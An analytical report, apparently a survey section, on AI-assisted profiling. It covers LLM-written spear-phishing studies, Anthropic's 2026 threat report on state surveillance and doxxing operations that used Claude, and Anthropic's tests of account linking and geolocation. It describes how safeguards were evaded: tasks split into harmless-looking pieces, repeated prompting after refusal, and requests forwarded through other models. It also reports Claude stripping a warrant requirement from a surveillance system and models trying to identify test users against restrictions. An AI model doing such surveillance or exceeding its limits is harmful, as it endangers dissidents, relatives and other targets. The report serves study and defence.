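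A phishing email can include only a few facts. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) had models write emails based on the public Instagram posts of 200 people. They found that 10 to 15 posts per person were enough, and that each email typically contained only one or two real details about the person. The models made up most of the rest. Human raters were less suspicious of these emails than of real phishing emails, but the researchers never sent the generated emails to anyone.

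In an experiment from before language models, knowing only who a target's friends were made phishing much more effective. Emails that seemed to come from a friend worked more than four times as often as conventional phishing emails, according to *An LLM Agent-Based Framework for Whaling Countermeasures* (Miyamoto, Iimura and Michishita, 2026). Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues give the rates as 72% and 16%.

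In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) came closest to holding the writing fixed. They had GPT-4o write emails to 180 working Americans, using nearly the same instructions each time but four levels of information about the recipient. The first level gave only the workplace. The second added the person's name and job title, the third their responsibilities, and the fourth a colleague's name and a shared project. Participants knew that the emails were simulated phishing and said what they would do with each one.

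The share who said they would click was 31.9% at the first level, about 36% at the next two and 43.0% at the fourth. Only the fourth differed clearly from the first. Among people who wouldn't click, the share who would report the email fell from 37% to 28%, so a security team might also learn later about a well-tailored attack.

Even this experiment didn't vary the profile alone, because GPT-4o could choose a new story and sender for each email. The information was also unusually good, because the participants had supplied it themselves. Real profiles contain mistakes, and participants often said that wrong details made them suspicious. One participant was told to bring lesson plans but doesn't write any. Public pages often lack the most useful facts, a colleague's name and a current project, but a stolen mailbox like those in the Enron collection contains many of them.

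### How much a profile adds

None of these experiments varied only the profile. Isolating its effect would require a trial in which one model writes every email about the same subject and from the same sender, and recipients randomly get an email based on their own profile, someone else's or none. The closest comparisons, by Kim, Czybik and Francia and their colleagues, suggest that tailoring multiplies the number of people who click, or who say they would, by between 1.2 and 2.1. This is far smaller than the 4.5-fold increase, from 12% to 54%, in the 2024 experiment.

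The effect may be larger now, because current models are far more capable than the ones tested. The models in these three studies and in the 2024 experiment all date from January 2025 or earlier, and Czybik and colleagues chose small ones that an attacker could run in secret. The researcher's 24.2% shows how much room those models had to improve.

How much the increase matters depends on whether the attacker needs a particular person. Suppose a generic email has a 5% chance of getting a click, a tailored one has a 10% chance, and any employee's account will do. With 100 generic emails, the chance of at least one click is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%, so profiles add almost nothing. If the attacker needs Ruth, because she has access to the plant's controls, a profile doubles the chance that she clicks. Profiles may still help in a mass campaign, because a filter can block 100 identical emails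 more easily than 100 different ones.

### Profiling one's own staff

An organisation can run the same tools on its own employees to find out what an attacker would learn. Heiding and colleagues suggest sorting public information about a person by whether it helps that person, an attacker or both, then removing whatever helps only the attacker. Ruth might want to stay in the conference programme because it helps her career, but delete the forum post about her mortgage.

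They haven't tested whether this reduces successful attacks, and the Braunschweig results give some reason to doubt it. People with the shortest profiles, roughly 350 words or fewer, clicked at least as often as people with longer ones. Deleting half of a long profile may therefore achieve little if a job title and a research topic remain, and universities can hardly hide those. Czybik and colleagues still recommend publishing fewer unnecessary details, but they consider technical controls more reliable than any other protection. One such control is requiring a second proof of identity, so that a stolen password isn't enough.

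Miyamoto and colleagues propose using profiles to screen email. Their system, designed for senior staff at Japanese universities, uses public information to work out how an attacker might approach a particular professor. It adds internal information, such as who approves payments, and a model checks the professor's incoming email against the resulting profile. In a preliminary experiment, the system's warnings suited the professors' work, but the researchers leave systematic evaluation for later.

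A filter may not need the profile. In the 2024 study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails without knowing anything about the recipients. It wrongly flagged none of the 18 genuine emails, but with so few, a filter that wrongly flags one genuine email in ten would still have a 15% chance of the same result. A profile might reduce false alarms by showing that a strange request is normal for a particular professor. But a file listing each senior employee's weak points and authority to make payments would also be very useful to a thief.

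## Surveillance and doxxing operations uncovered in 2026

The phishing experiments used profiles only to get targets to click. Police forces, spies and political activists also use profiles to decide whom to watch, recruit, threaten or expose. On 10 September 2026, Anthropic published a threat report on people who had used Claude for such purposes. It covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026.

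The operators used Claude to read posts, messages or lists of names and report what they implied about people, and to write programs that collect, join or search personal data. Some operations did both, but the two uses call for different safeguards. A developer can train a model to refuse to write a dossier on a dissident, but a request for a page that searches a database by phone number looks like ordinary programming. Closing an account also stops the analysis, but programs Claude has already finished keep working without it.

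### Dossiers on religious leaders and Israelis

One China-based operation, which Anthropic labels GTG-14020, used Claude to write dossiers on religious leaders and members of the Chinese diaspora. The targets, some of them private citizens, included Catholic cardinals in Asia, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhists, and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans.

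People chose the targets and supplied the templates. Claude translated and summarised material in several languages, then filled in the templates in Chinese. Each template covered the target's activities relating to China, any scandals, and *zhuāshǒu*, or "grab handles", a Communist Party term for leverage. The operation also collected birth dates, immigration dates and the floor plans of religious buildings. Anthropic believes that the operation served the Chinese state, and one user mentioned working for the state as an information security officer. Anthropic doesn't report what anyone did with the dossiers.

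It describes the saving in labour in two ways: in its account of the case, one operator did the work of a team, while in its overview, a unit that once had many teams of analysts had shrunk to a single office producing thousands of investigations a month. The difference affects how carefully anyone could check the results. If the total was 3,000 a month, one person working 160 hours would have about three minutes for each investigation, and an office of ten would have about half an hour. In three minutes, hardly anyone would notice that Claude had attributed one priest's scandal to another priest with the same name.

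An Iran-linked actor, GTG-30004, automated more of the work. It already had a list of targets, and it used Claude to build and run a system that gathered public information about them. The system profiled hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora. It didn't have to choose the targets, but it did have to match each fact to the right person. Anthropic gives no error rate. In the 2024 phishing experiment, 4% of profiles described the wrong person, and at that rate 20 out of 500 profiles would be wrong.

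The same actor was separately disguising a password-stealing program, so the profiles may have been meant to support hacking. They could equally have supported threats or physical surveillance. Anthropic doesn't describe any later use of them, so the only documented harm is the profiling.

Other operators used Claude to sort large numbers of strangers. A commercial surveillance platform gave it social media posts in batches of about 25 and asked for each author's location, demographic group and political leanings, with a confidence rating. Anthropic banned the account while the platform was still being piloted. An Iranian security unit analyzed 155,216 tweets and flagged 39 accounts as opposition or diaspora. Nobody outside the unit can tell how many of the 39 belonged to opponents of the government. The unit's case-management system held each subject's national identity number, beliefs and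 criminal record, along with a tab marked "action", so a wrong label could have had serious consequences.

### Choosing whom to recruit in Syria

A China-aligned actor, GTG-14010, went further and contacted people in search of informants who could report on Uyghur fighters in the new Syrian army. The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang, in western China. The Chinese government designates the fighters' units as terrorist.

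The actor used separate tools to copy messages in bulk from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude then matched identities across platforms, mapped people's connections, and profiled those who might be open to an approach, looking for money problems, separation from family and loss of faith in the cause. The actor also singled out people with relatives still in Xinjiang.

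Next, Claude planned how to approach the targets over several days. It drafted messages in Syrian Arabic, which the actor didn't know, and translated replies as they came in. The actor also had Claude play an expert consultant who checked the messages for mistakes in dialect and military vocabulary. The actor offered some of the targets money. Claude formatted the results for what Anthropic suspects was a handover to a case officer, the person who would manage the informant.

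In the OPM case, a Chinese service needed people it trusted with secrets who could read English well. Here the model handled the Arabic, so the actor didn't have to let an Arabic speaker in on the operation. The model provided uplift in depth as well as scale, since this actor could hardly have kept up such conversations alone.

It is harder to judge whether the profiles identified the right people, since Heuer thought more information helped least with questions like whether a person would betray his friends. But a recruiter working through an anonymous account can risk more wrong guesses than one who has to meet a diplomat in person. If one candidate in 20 would agree (an invented rate), approaching 50 would give a 92% chance of recruiting at least one informant. Some candidates would warn others, making later attempts harder.

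The threat to relatives depends on who holds the profile. A fraudster can do little with the fact that a man's mother lives in Xinjiang, but the Chinese police can visit her. Anthropic assesses with low confidence that the actor was a contractor for Chinese state security, and it doesn't report whether anyone agreed to inform or any relative was harmed.

Like the deanonymisation study, this case supports treating reconnaissance as a danger of its own, because none of the work Anthropic attributes to Claude here required breaking into a computer. However, the actor needed access to the chat groups, and Anthropic doesn't explain how the actor got it.

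### Handbooks on the US Navy

Another Iran-linked actor, GTG-30005, used Claude as an analyst and engineer. With Claude's help, the actor built a program that assembled public information into targeting handbooks on American naval forces. The handbooks included identifiers that ships and aircraft broadcast, a list of websites that reveal naval movements, and scripts for querying commercial satellite images. They also included a roster of US personnel that the actor compiled from captions of public military photographs. Claude also catalogued known weaknesses in equipment used on ships.

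Basu (2026), in *Anthropic report*, lists this operation first among the most alarming cases and describes it as using Claude to help target American naval forces. Targeting those forces was evidently the purpose, but Anthropic doesn't report that anyone used the handbooks in an attack, or that they contained anything new to the Iranian side.

A handbook that lists where to look for a ship can help an attacker find it, even if the handbook doesn't give the ship's position. A ship sailing at 20 knots covers 480 nautical miles in a day, so a day-old satellite image is a poor guide to its current position, but the list stays useful for longer. A navy with its own radar and drones would probably gain less from the handbook than a militia with neither.

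The roster is more worrying for the sailors themselves. Someone could use a sailor's name to approach, impersonate or threaten that sailor, or to find their family, whereas an attack on a ship doesn't require names. The Navy published each photograph deliberately, and each caption named only a few people. But an agent can read every caption with little effort, so the sailors lose the practical obscurity that the Supreme Court described in 1989. Anthropic mentions no attempt to contact anyone on the list.

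### A search engine for exposing people

In spring 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist, GTG-50029, attacked European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the hacker had broken into at least 14. The hacker used agents to look for weaknesses, and Claude helped develop a new way of breaking into websites. The stolen databases, an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes, held details of party members and donors. The hacker also took a mailbox of 15,000 messages and student applications, some from minors, and about 140,000 records from one campaign platform that included people's political opinions.

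The hacker paid for little of the computing because the campaign ran for a month on stolen access keys, which billed the use of AI models to the keys' owners. An attacker with stolen keys can use even expensive models at almost no cost.

The hacker then used Claude to help build a search engine for doxxing (publishing people's private details so that others can harass them). It combined the newly stolen files with tens of millions of rows of older breach data, including national health identifiers and information from the justice system. The program standardized phone and identity numbers, matched records across the collections and ranked the results.

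Suppose Ruth Tarrow had given money to a political party whose donor list includes her phone number with a country code. The pet-food shop's list has the same number without the code, next to her address. A simple search would miss the match, but once a program has put both numbers in the same format, a database can link her donation to her home address without a language model reading the records. Claude helped one person write software that might otherwise have required a small team.

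The hacker published the search engine on the dark web, where visitors could search by name for people linked to the targeted movement. This is the best-documented harm among the surveillance and doxxing cases, because both the theft and the publication happened. Publication was enough to cause harm, as it was for the priest exposed through his use of Grindr. Anthropic doesn't report that anyone used the site to find and attack a supporter, though it would have no obvious way of knowing.

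Euronews' *L'IA d'Anthropic utilisée pour pirater plusieurs organisations d’extrême droite françaises* (2026) identifies the victims as French far-right organisations, a detail Anthropic does not give. Paquette (2026), in *Comment un hacker a constitué un gigantesque fichier de sympathisants d’extrême droite*, describes what appears to be the same campaign, which targeted members of a far-right party, people connected with a training institute, users of a discussion forum and subscribers to the magazine Frontières. Rahmoune (2026), in *Fuites chez Frontières*, reported the same day that the data of tens of thousands of the magazine's subscribers were at risk.

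Paquette's account differs from Anthropic's in two ways. Paquette leaves open whether the attacker was one person or a team, while Anthropic credits the whole search engine to one person. If it was a team, the case is weaker evidence that AI lets an individual do a group's work. Paquette also reports that the attacker used at least one other model, a Chinese one, to collect and sort the data. If so, a refusal from Claude might only have delayed the attacker.

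Hacking tests would cover part of this operation, the break-ins that gave the hacker new lists of members and donors. But the older breach data were already in circulation, and someone could build a similar search engine from those data alone, without breaking into anything. GNET, a research network that studies extremists' use of technology, describes AI-powered tools for doxxing, harassment and extortion that sellers market specifically to extremist communities. It also notes that cybercriminals, rather than extremists, have caused the most sophisticated harms so far.

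### The surveillance system in Mali

Mali's state intelligence service already had the power to demand data from phone companies, but it seems to have lacked engineers. According to Anthropic, a single subscriber, probably an independent consultant in the capital, Bamako, used Claude to do most of the engineering for a national surveillance system (case GTG-50027). The system covered all three of the country's mobile operators and roughly 25 million SIM cards.

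The system takes in call records, text messages and voice calls. It can recognise a person's voice after they change SIM cards, flag people who use encryption, infer secret meetings and match people against the national biometric registry. On request, language models running on the service's own computers write a dossier on the user of any phone number. The consultant chose these functions and had Claude design and write the software for them.

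Anthropic states that Claude designed the software rather than analysing anyone's data, and that the finished platform uses only local models. Some press coverage does not make this distinction clear. Traoré's *Mali : Anthropic dénonce l'utilisation de l'IA Claude* reports that the intelligence service itself is said to use Claude to monitor the 25 million SIM cards. One sentence in Anthropic's account may have encouraged this reading, because it says the consultant directed Claude to generate dossiers.

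Anthropic banned the account, which stopped the consultant's design work with Claude but left the platform running. Once the system was in place, a better rule against Claude writing dossiers would not have helped either, because a different model writes them. Summarising a table of calls and locations is easier than finding an affair in a mailbox, so a modest local model may be good enough.

At the consultant's request, Claude also removed the warrant requirement from the part of the system that writes dossiers. Malian law requires a court order before anyone discloses certain surveillance records. Obtaining an order takes time and the court may refuse, which limits how many people an officer investigates, much as the cost of having police follow someone once did. The platform removed both this legal obstacle and the labour of compiling a file.

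Anthropic notes that the US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented the detention and abduction of opposition figures and journalists by Malian security services, but it doesn't connect any of those cases to the platform. It is also unclear how much Claude helped, because governments can buy surveillance systems from commercial vendors. Claude may have given Mali a cheaper alternative to a system it would otherwise have bought, or a system it could never have had.

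### What Claude refused to do

Anthropic banned 16 accounts involved in GTG-34007, an Iranian operation. The accounts belonged to two units that Anthropic links, with high confidence, to Iran's paramilitary and domestic security agencies. Claude refused the units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but Anthropic's safeguards did not block many of their requests for surveillance software. One unit used Claude to build a browser add-on that looked like a prayer timetable but collected people's identities from social networks. It also built tools to link phone numbers to names and to identify users of a messaging service.

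The other unit had Claude build a new front end for the case-management system. The same unit analysed the 155,216 tweets, so Claude did not refuse every request for analysis. Claude apparently treated an open request to profile someone differently from a request for social network analysis, although both could put a person on a watchlist.

Claude was similarly inconsistent in other operations. In the Syrian operation, it declined to help with covert interrogation and with creating fake personas on a large scale, but it still profiled people by their weaknesses. In China, an actor linked to the police asked for a weekly report on suppressing unrest. Claude refused at first, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control", which could mean a coercive summons or close monitoring of their movements. This was one of three related operations,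 and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude complied over many sessions in another. One of the three involved a state security bureau that profiled activists abroad and asked for the meeting point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver.

Engineering requests are hard to judge because the same code has legitimate uses. A hospital needs to find a patient's records by identity number, and a bank needs to recognise that two accounts belong to one customer. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian actor who was building spyware, but Anthropic's safeguards worked less consistently when the actor divided the project into small tasks that each looked harmless.

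A developer can instead review everything that an account does. In an invented example, a surveillance project takes 200 requests, and a monitor has a 2% chance of flagging each one. The chance that it flags at least one is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. But if it also wrongly flags one ordinary request in 1,000, it will flag about 18% of honest programmers whose projects are the same size. Account-level monitoring therefore needs either a very low rate of false alarms or many human reviewers, and it has to detect the surveillance before the project is finished.

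### Surveillance on other companies' models

Anthropic also found surveillance by people who had not chosen to use Claude. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, was secretly forwarding some customers' requests to Claude and returning Claude's answers as Kimi's. One of those customers, who Anthropic thinks probably had links to the Chinese military, had loaded surveillance records of a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu to find out whether the person was behaving abnormally.

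DeepSeek, another Chinese AI company, was forwarding requests too. Some came from engineers building a case-management system for a city police force in China. The engineers had made a tool that used national identity numbers to compare people's movements with police records.

The Chengdu user wanted help with analysis and the police engineers wanted help with programming. Both thought they were using a Chinese model, and Anthropic saw their work only because the companies had forwarded it. That supports the suspicion, raised after the 2025 espionage campaign, that states do much of this work where no American company can see it, and it limits what any one developer's safeguards can achieve.

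### What outsiders can confirm

Nearly everything known about these operations comes from Anthropic, whose product the operators used. As with the 2025 campaigns, that is a reason for caution, although Anthropic also admits to several failures of its safeguards. It chose the most notable and novel cases it had found, so they don't show how common such misuse is or how often Claude refuses.

Anthropic can see what an operator types and what Claude produces, but usually not whether a dossier reached an official or what the official did next. Its claims that one person did a team's work are judgements about how much Claude helped, not measurements.

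Independent evidence supports a few details. Anthropic links the commercial platform that sorted posts in batches of 25 to a company called S2T. In February 2023, the journalism network Forbidden Stories described an S2T product based on a brochure in leaked Colombian military files, and the product's functions closely matched what Anthropic saw. The match supports Anthropic's identification of the company, but it doesn't show that S2T's later steps, such as infiltrating private groups and breaking into phones, took place with Claude's help.

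In July 2026, Microsoft published a report on a method that a Russian espionage group had used against hotel guests. The group took over Wi-Fi services at companies that supply hotels, then combined guest records with data from guests' devices to identify Ukrainian officials, drone makers and others. Anthropic describes the same method in its account of the group's use of Claude. Microsoft's report corroborates the method but not how much AI contributed.

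English-language news coverage mostly relays Anthropic's findings. In *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, Sabin (2026) attributes the activity to state-run surveillance operations around the world. That fits the Iranian units, but Anthropic is less certain about some of the others. It attributes two of the Chinese operations to contractors, one with low confidence and the other with medium confidence. Basu suggests that leading AI companies are becoming "unlikely intelligence agencies" because they can see hostile operations in progress. If so, readers can rarely inspect the sources behind their evidence, as with other intelligence reports.

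The surveillance operators used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not its most capable ones, Fable and Mythos. The stronger models' safeguards may have deterred them, or they may not have needed more capable models. Weaker models can easily translate posts, fill in templates and write database software, so a safeguard that applies only to the most capable models would miss much of this work. Locating a person from a few fragments of information is harder, and Anthropic published tests of that ability on the same day as the threat report.

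## Anthropic's tests of finding and locating people

Anthropic's threat report describes what operators asked Claude to do, but not how often Claude got it right, because Anthropic usually couldn't tell. Tests can measure accuracy because the researchers know the correct answers. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies what AI models could do if misused, ran three tests of what intelligence services call "find and fix". The models had to work out which accounts belonged to the same person, where someone took a photograph, and where someone lived.

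### Linking accounts in two invented protest movements

A protester may use one name on Telegram and another on Instagram. Linking the two accounts gives an investigator a fuller profile. The investigator can then sort the people behind the accounts into targets with useful information, close associates of those targets, and everyone else. The Iranian unit did a rougher version of this work when it picked 39 accounts out of 155,216 tweets.

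Anthropic used models to write the posts of fictional people in two protest movements, one in Mexico City and one in Kolkata, across WhatsApp, Telegram, Instagram and Facebook. It made 200 tasks from them: 68 easy, 68 medium and 64 hard. The difficulty depended on such things as the number of accounts and how little evidence connected them. Anthropic scored both the linking and the sorting by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

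F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score is low if either precision or recall is low. A model that linked every account to every other would have 100% recall, but if only 1% of its links were correct, its F1 would be about 2%. A model with 75% precision and 60% recall would have an F1 of 67%.

A model with 90% precision and 53% recall would get the same combined score as one with 53% precision and 90% recall. The difference matters to the people under investigation, because one in ten of the links would be wrong in the first case and almost half in the second. Anthropic reports only the combined score, so it is unclear whether the models tend to make wrong links or miss correct ones.

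Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, came closest to the best possible linking score at every level of difficulty. Anthropic thinks a perfect score is very unlikely to be possible because of how it generated the posts. Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model, did about as well as the leading models on easy and medium tasks but fell behind on hard ones, which had more irrelevant material and characters who took more care to hide. Scores for sorting people were closer together. Mythos Preview again did best, and Sonnet 5, a smaller Claude model, did worst. Kimi K3 was level with Mythos 5 and Opus 5.

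Anthropic treats these results as a rough comparison of models, not as a measure of how well any of them would do on real people. The invented posts contain repetitive, artificial phrasing, which could make the test too easy if one character's two accounts share the same odd phrases, or too hard if all the characters sound alike.

Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes on average to produce its whole assessment, while Anthropic estimates that a person would need about 2.5 hours just to read the roughly 37,000 words in the median task. Reading 1,000 tasks of that length would take one person 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work, but 1,000 copies of the model could finish them all in about 11 minutes. No human analysts took the test, so nobody knows whether they would have made fewer mistakes.

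### Placing photographs

For the photograph test, Anthropic used 6,000 pictures from a public collection of Flickr photos with precise coordinates attached, and hid the coordinates from the models. It sampled the pictures by continent and left out those that nobody could place, such as extreme close-ups. The models had no reverse image search or other tools, so they had to rely on what they had learned in training.

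| Model | Median error | Placed within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% |
| Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% |

Half of even the best model's guesses were off by more than 37 km. A circle with that radius covers about 4,300 square kilometres, almost three times the area of Greater London, so a typical guess wouldn't locate a person's home. The share of photos placed within 1 km is a better measure of the danger to an individual, although tens of thousands of people can live within 1 km of a point in a dense city.

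The median also doesn't show how large the worst errors are. In *Not Where You Think* (2026), an outside study that used different pictures, Google's Gemini-3-Flash had a median error of 9 km but a mean error of 521 km, because a few guesses were very far off. That median is a quarter of Mythos Preview's, although Gemini-3-Flash is a small, cheap model. The pictures and the task setup can evidently matter as much as the model, so median errors from different studies aren't comparable.

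Anthropic thinks the Mythos models did much better than Opus 5 because they know more about the world and see more in a picture. For example, Mythos 5 identified a pub in one photo as the Stags Head in Cape Town. A more famous pub of the same name in New Zealand misled the other two Claude models. Sonnet 5 answered Wellington, and Opus 5, after some confusion, answered Melbourne.

The photos were public, so some of them might have been in the models' training data, along with their coordinates. Anthropic repeated the test on photos from after the training cutoff, and the results were similar.

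Someone who wants to locate a person will usually have more than one photo. If a model has a 24% chance of placing any given photo within 1 km, and ten photos come from ten unrelated places, there is a 94% chance that it places at least one within 1 km. The attacker would still have to work out which guesses were right, and Anthropic doesn't report whether the models were more confident in those.

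### The comparison with GeoGuessr players

Anthropic concludes that the best models are approaching superhuman ability at locating outdoor photos. But no people attempted the 6,000 photos, so Anthropic compared the models with players of GeoGuessr, an online game in which people guess the location of a Street View scene. *PIGEON* (Haas, Skreta and colleagues, 2023) reports median errors from 458 matches of 151 km for players in the Champion Division (the top 0.01%), 174 km for the Master Division and 1,714 km for the Gold Division. By this measure, the two Mythos models outperform Champion players, Opus 5 roughly equals a Master player, and Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 fall between Master and Gold.

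This comparison is only a proxy and could be wrong in either direction. Players could turn around and move along the street, while the models got one still image. But players were also racing an opponent, and the scenes got harder with each round. PIGEON, a program Haas and colleagues built to play the game, had a median error of 44 km on a test set of 5,000 locations but a larger error in the matches, which they attribute to the rising difficulty. The human players would presumably also have done better on ordinary scenes.

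The pictures also differ, because Street View shows whatever is beside a road, while people tend to photograph things worth looking at. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that models did best on images like those on social media and struggled with less distinctive scenes. Even a champion works differently from an investigator, who can spend a whole day on one photo with maps, satellite images and reverse image search.

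A closer comparison is PIGEOTTO, an older program that Haas and colleagues also trained, using more than four million photos from Flickr and Wikipedia. On a set of Flickr photos, it had a median error of 383 km and placed 10.4% within 1 km, almost exactly the same as Sonnet 5 in Anthropic's test. Mythos Preview's median error was about a tenth of that, though some of the improvement may be because Anthropic removed pictures that were hopeless to locate.

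Haas and colleagues decided not to release their trained models, partly because of the risk of misuse. Three years later, anyone can download Kimi K3. Nobody built it specifically to locate photographs, but it had about the same median error as their PIGEOTTO model and placed more photos within 1 km of their true location.

### Finding a home from a week of tweets

For the text test, Anthropic used GeoText, a collection of geotagged tweets from 2010 by 9,475 people in the contiguous United States. The dataset replaces every username with a pseudonym. The models read one week of a person's posts and estimated where that person lived, with access to a restricted search tool.

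Earlier studies of this dataset, such as *Exploiting Text and Network Context for Geolocation of Social Media Users* (2015), took the location of a person's first tweet as the correct answer. Anthropic instead used the centre of the small area from which the person had sent the most tweets. That place is more likely to be a home, though it could be an office or a lecture hall. Of the 1,895 people in the test set, 1,697 had such an area.

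The median error was 20.1 km for Mythos Preview, 20.9 km for Mythos 5 and 21.7 km for Opus 5. It was 26.4 km for Kimi K3 and 31.0 km for GLM 5.2, both Chinese open-weight models, and 31.3 km for Sonnet 5. Always guessing New York City, where many of the users lived, would have given a median error of 727 km. The models could therefore usually identify the right metropolitan area but not the neighbourhood.

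*Confounds and Consequences in Geotagged Twitter Data* (2015) cites a median error of 120 km for a 2012 method that also covered the continental United States. The data differed, so the comparison is only a rough sign of progress. The same paper warns that people who attach coordinates to their tweets may differ from other users, which could make such tests overstate or understate accuracy for some kinds of people.

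The tweets have been online for 16 years, so the models might have memorised the answers. To check, Anthropic gave each model the pseudonyms of 185 other users, without any tweets, and asked where they lived. The models' median errors were 800 to 2,000 km, worse than the 677 km that always guessing New York would have given.

This is good evidence that the models hadn't memorised a list of users and locations. It is weaker evidence against other kinds of recall, since a model that doesn't recognise a pseudonym might still recall something when it reads the tweets. Anthropic also checked the search records and found no attempts to retrieve the dataset.

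At least one of the six models reliably placed 135 people, or 8%, within 1 km of home. Anthropic looked at how:

- 95 of them (70%) had given their location away, for example by naming a student residence, a bar or a street.
- 17 (13%) had revealed it indirectly, through dialect, slang, local broadcasters, transit lines or sports teams.
- 23 (17%) were mostly lucky guesses. The model worked out the city and chose its centre, and the person happened to live nearby.

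Without the lucky guesses, the figure falls from 8% to 6.6%. An attacker with one model should expect a lower rate than that, because the 6.6% counts a success by any of the six models. An attacker who ran all six would get up to six different answers for each person and would have to choose among them.

For people concerned about their privacy, the 17 are more troubling than the 95, because people can avoid naming their street but few think of a complaint about a late bus as a clue to their address.

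### Restrictions on the models

Anthropic deliberately limited the models in the text test. A monitor blocked any search that contained a user's pseudonym or a passage copied from that user's posts, and Anthropic also restricted identifying the users. Anthropic suspects that models would locate people more accurately with unrestricted search, permission to identify them and several rounds of work on each profile, and that the gap between the best models and the rest might widen. It is wary of testing this because doing so would mean building a better tool for locating real people.

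Despite the restrictions, the models regularly tried to identify users. One user's memorial post for a grandmother included her surname. Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview each searched family records for the surname and found the metropolitan area where the family lived, but their final answers were 87 to 95 km from the user's home.

Anthropic's suspicion is reasonable, because an attacker's agent wouldn't face these limits. But further searching can also produce a convincing wrong answer, as it did in the grandmother's case. The restricted search may not have helped much. Kimi K3 searched for only 57% of users and still did better than Sonnet 5, which searched for almost all of them.

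### What the tests leave out

The account-linking test used invented people, and the other two used material that its owners had published. None of the tests included stolen files, which can make finding someone much easier. A model might struggle to work out Ruth Tarrow's address from her posts, but the stolen list from the pet-food shop contains it. Stolen files also bring problems that these tests don't measure, such as duplicates, outdated addresses and thousands of irrelevant pages.

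Each test also covers one step, while a profiler has to combine several, and only a test of the whole process could show how often a model would succeed. If a model linked the right accounts 80% of the time and then found the right neighbourhood 25% of the time (both figures are invented), it would get both right for 20% of people. The real figure could be lower if a mistake in linking sends the later search to the wrong city, or higher because a photo and a post that point to the same street support each other.

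None of the tests covers finding ways to put pressure on a person. They also don't cover locating someone at a particular time, since a photo shows where its owner once stood and a home address doesn't show when someone is in. Anthropic acknowledges that the tests are closer to identifying people in big cities for further monitoring than to tracking a moving target on a thinly populated battlefield.

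Anthropic didn't measure uplift directly. At most, it compared the models' reading speed and photo errors with figures for people who hadn't done the same tasks.

### The gap to open-weight models

The gap between Kimi K3 and the best closed model depends on the measure. When locating photos, Kimi K3's median error was ten times Mythos Preview's, but it placed 16.7% of them within 1 km, about 70% of Mythos Preview's rate and nearly as many as Opus 5. It apparently recognises many places precisely and is badly wrong about many others. For an attacker with hundreds of photos of one person, the accurate locations may matter more than the median error.

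The gap was narrower still on text, at about six kilometres, possibly because the tweets often named a place and most models can look up a place name. *AI Knows Where You Are* (2025), a study of photos from South Korea, found a similar pattern. Adding captions with explicit clues improved every model's accuracy, but it helped the weaker models most, which narrowed the gap between models.

Kimi K3's weakness on the hard linking tasks is somewhat reassuring for people who hide carefully, such as dissidents and informants, but it may not last. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, researchers think China's embrace of open-weight models is closing its gap with the United States.

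Since anyone can run Kimi K3 on their own computers, closed models' safeguards protect people mainly from attackers who need more ability than Kimi K3 provides, and in these tests the closed models' advantage was often small. Anthropic uses the results to argue for protecting democracies' lead in AI chips, a policy that would also hold back its Chinese competitors, so it would be useful for someone else to repeat the comparison.

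### Newer models and outside reactions

The published results don't include several stronger models that Anthropic has released. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, a safety report published nine days before the tests, lists no test of how well the model finds or locates people, but it does cover whether the model agrees to help. In long simulated conversations about tracking and surveillance, Mythos 5.1 behaved worse than Mythos 5, although Anthropic says that further safeguards on its products reduced the problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, from later in September, also reports a decline on this subject.

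These results measure a model's willingness to track people, which is separate from its ability to do so. A model that refuses every such request could still be very good at tracking, and a user who got past the refusals would have full use of that ability.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Mythos 5.2, released in November, has better vision. Anthropic partly credits vision for the Mythos models' success at locating photos, so the new model probably locates them more accurately, but Anthropic hasn't published a figure. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) goes through the new system card by topic, and its list of topics includes biology and hacking but not locating people. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page features a study of a newer open-weight model, GLM-5.3, but the study is about hacking.

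Customers need Anthropic's approval to use Mythos, but Anthropic sells the same underlying model to everyone as Fable. Anthropic says Fable's extra safeguards cover cybersecurity and biology. Working out where someone took a holiday photo falls outside both areas.

The tests have attracted little outside attention. News coverage, such as The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), focused on the misuse cases, and no outside group appears to have repeated the tests or published a detailed criticism of them. *Not Where You Think* supports the general finding that current models can locate many photos precisely, since Gemini-3-Flash placed 26% of the paper's pictures within 1 km and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini placed 17%. The account-linking results have had no similar outside check.

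## How to measure what a model adds

Anthropic's tests scored models on separate steps of reconnaissance but didn't have people do the same tasks, so the tests measured skill rather than uplift. Most other benchmarks also test one thing at a time. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of how AI agents can leak private data, found that each benchmark it covered tested only one place where data can leak, such as a database or the agent's memory. Skill at one step is a poor guide to skill at the next. In tests reviewed in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, models sorted open-source material well enough for large-scale use under supervision, but systematically failed to identify basics such as the names of the actors involved. Wen and Li's AgentDoxx tests the whole process of getting from an interview to a name, but it compares models with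 each other, not with investigators.

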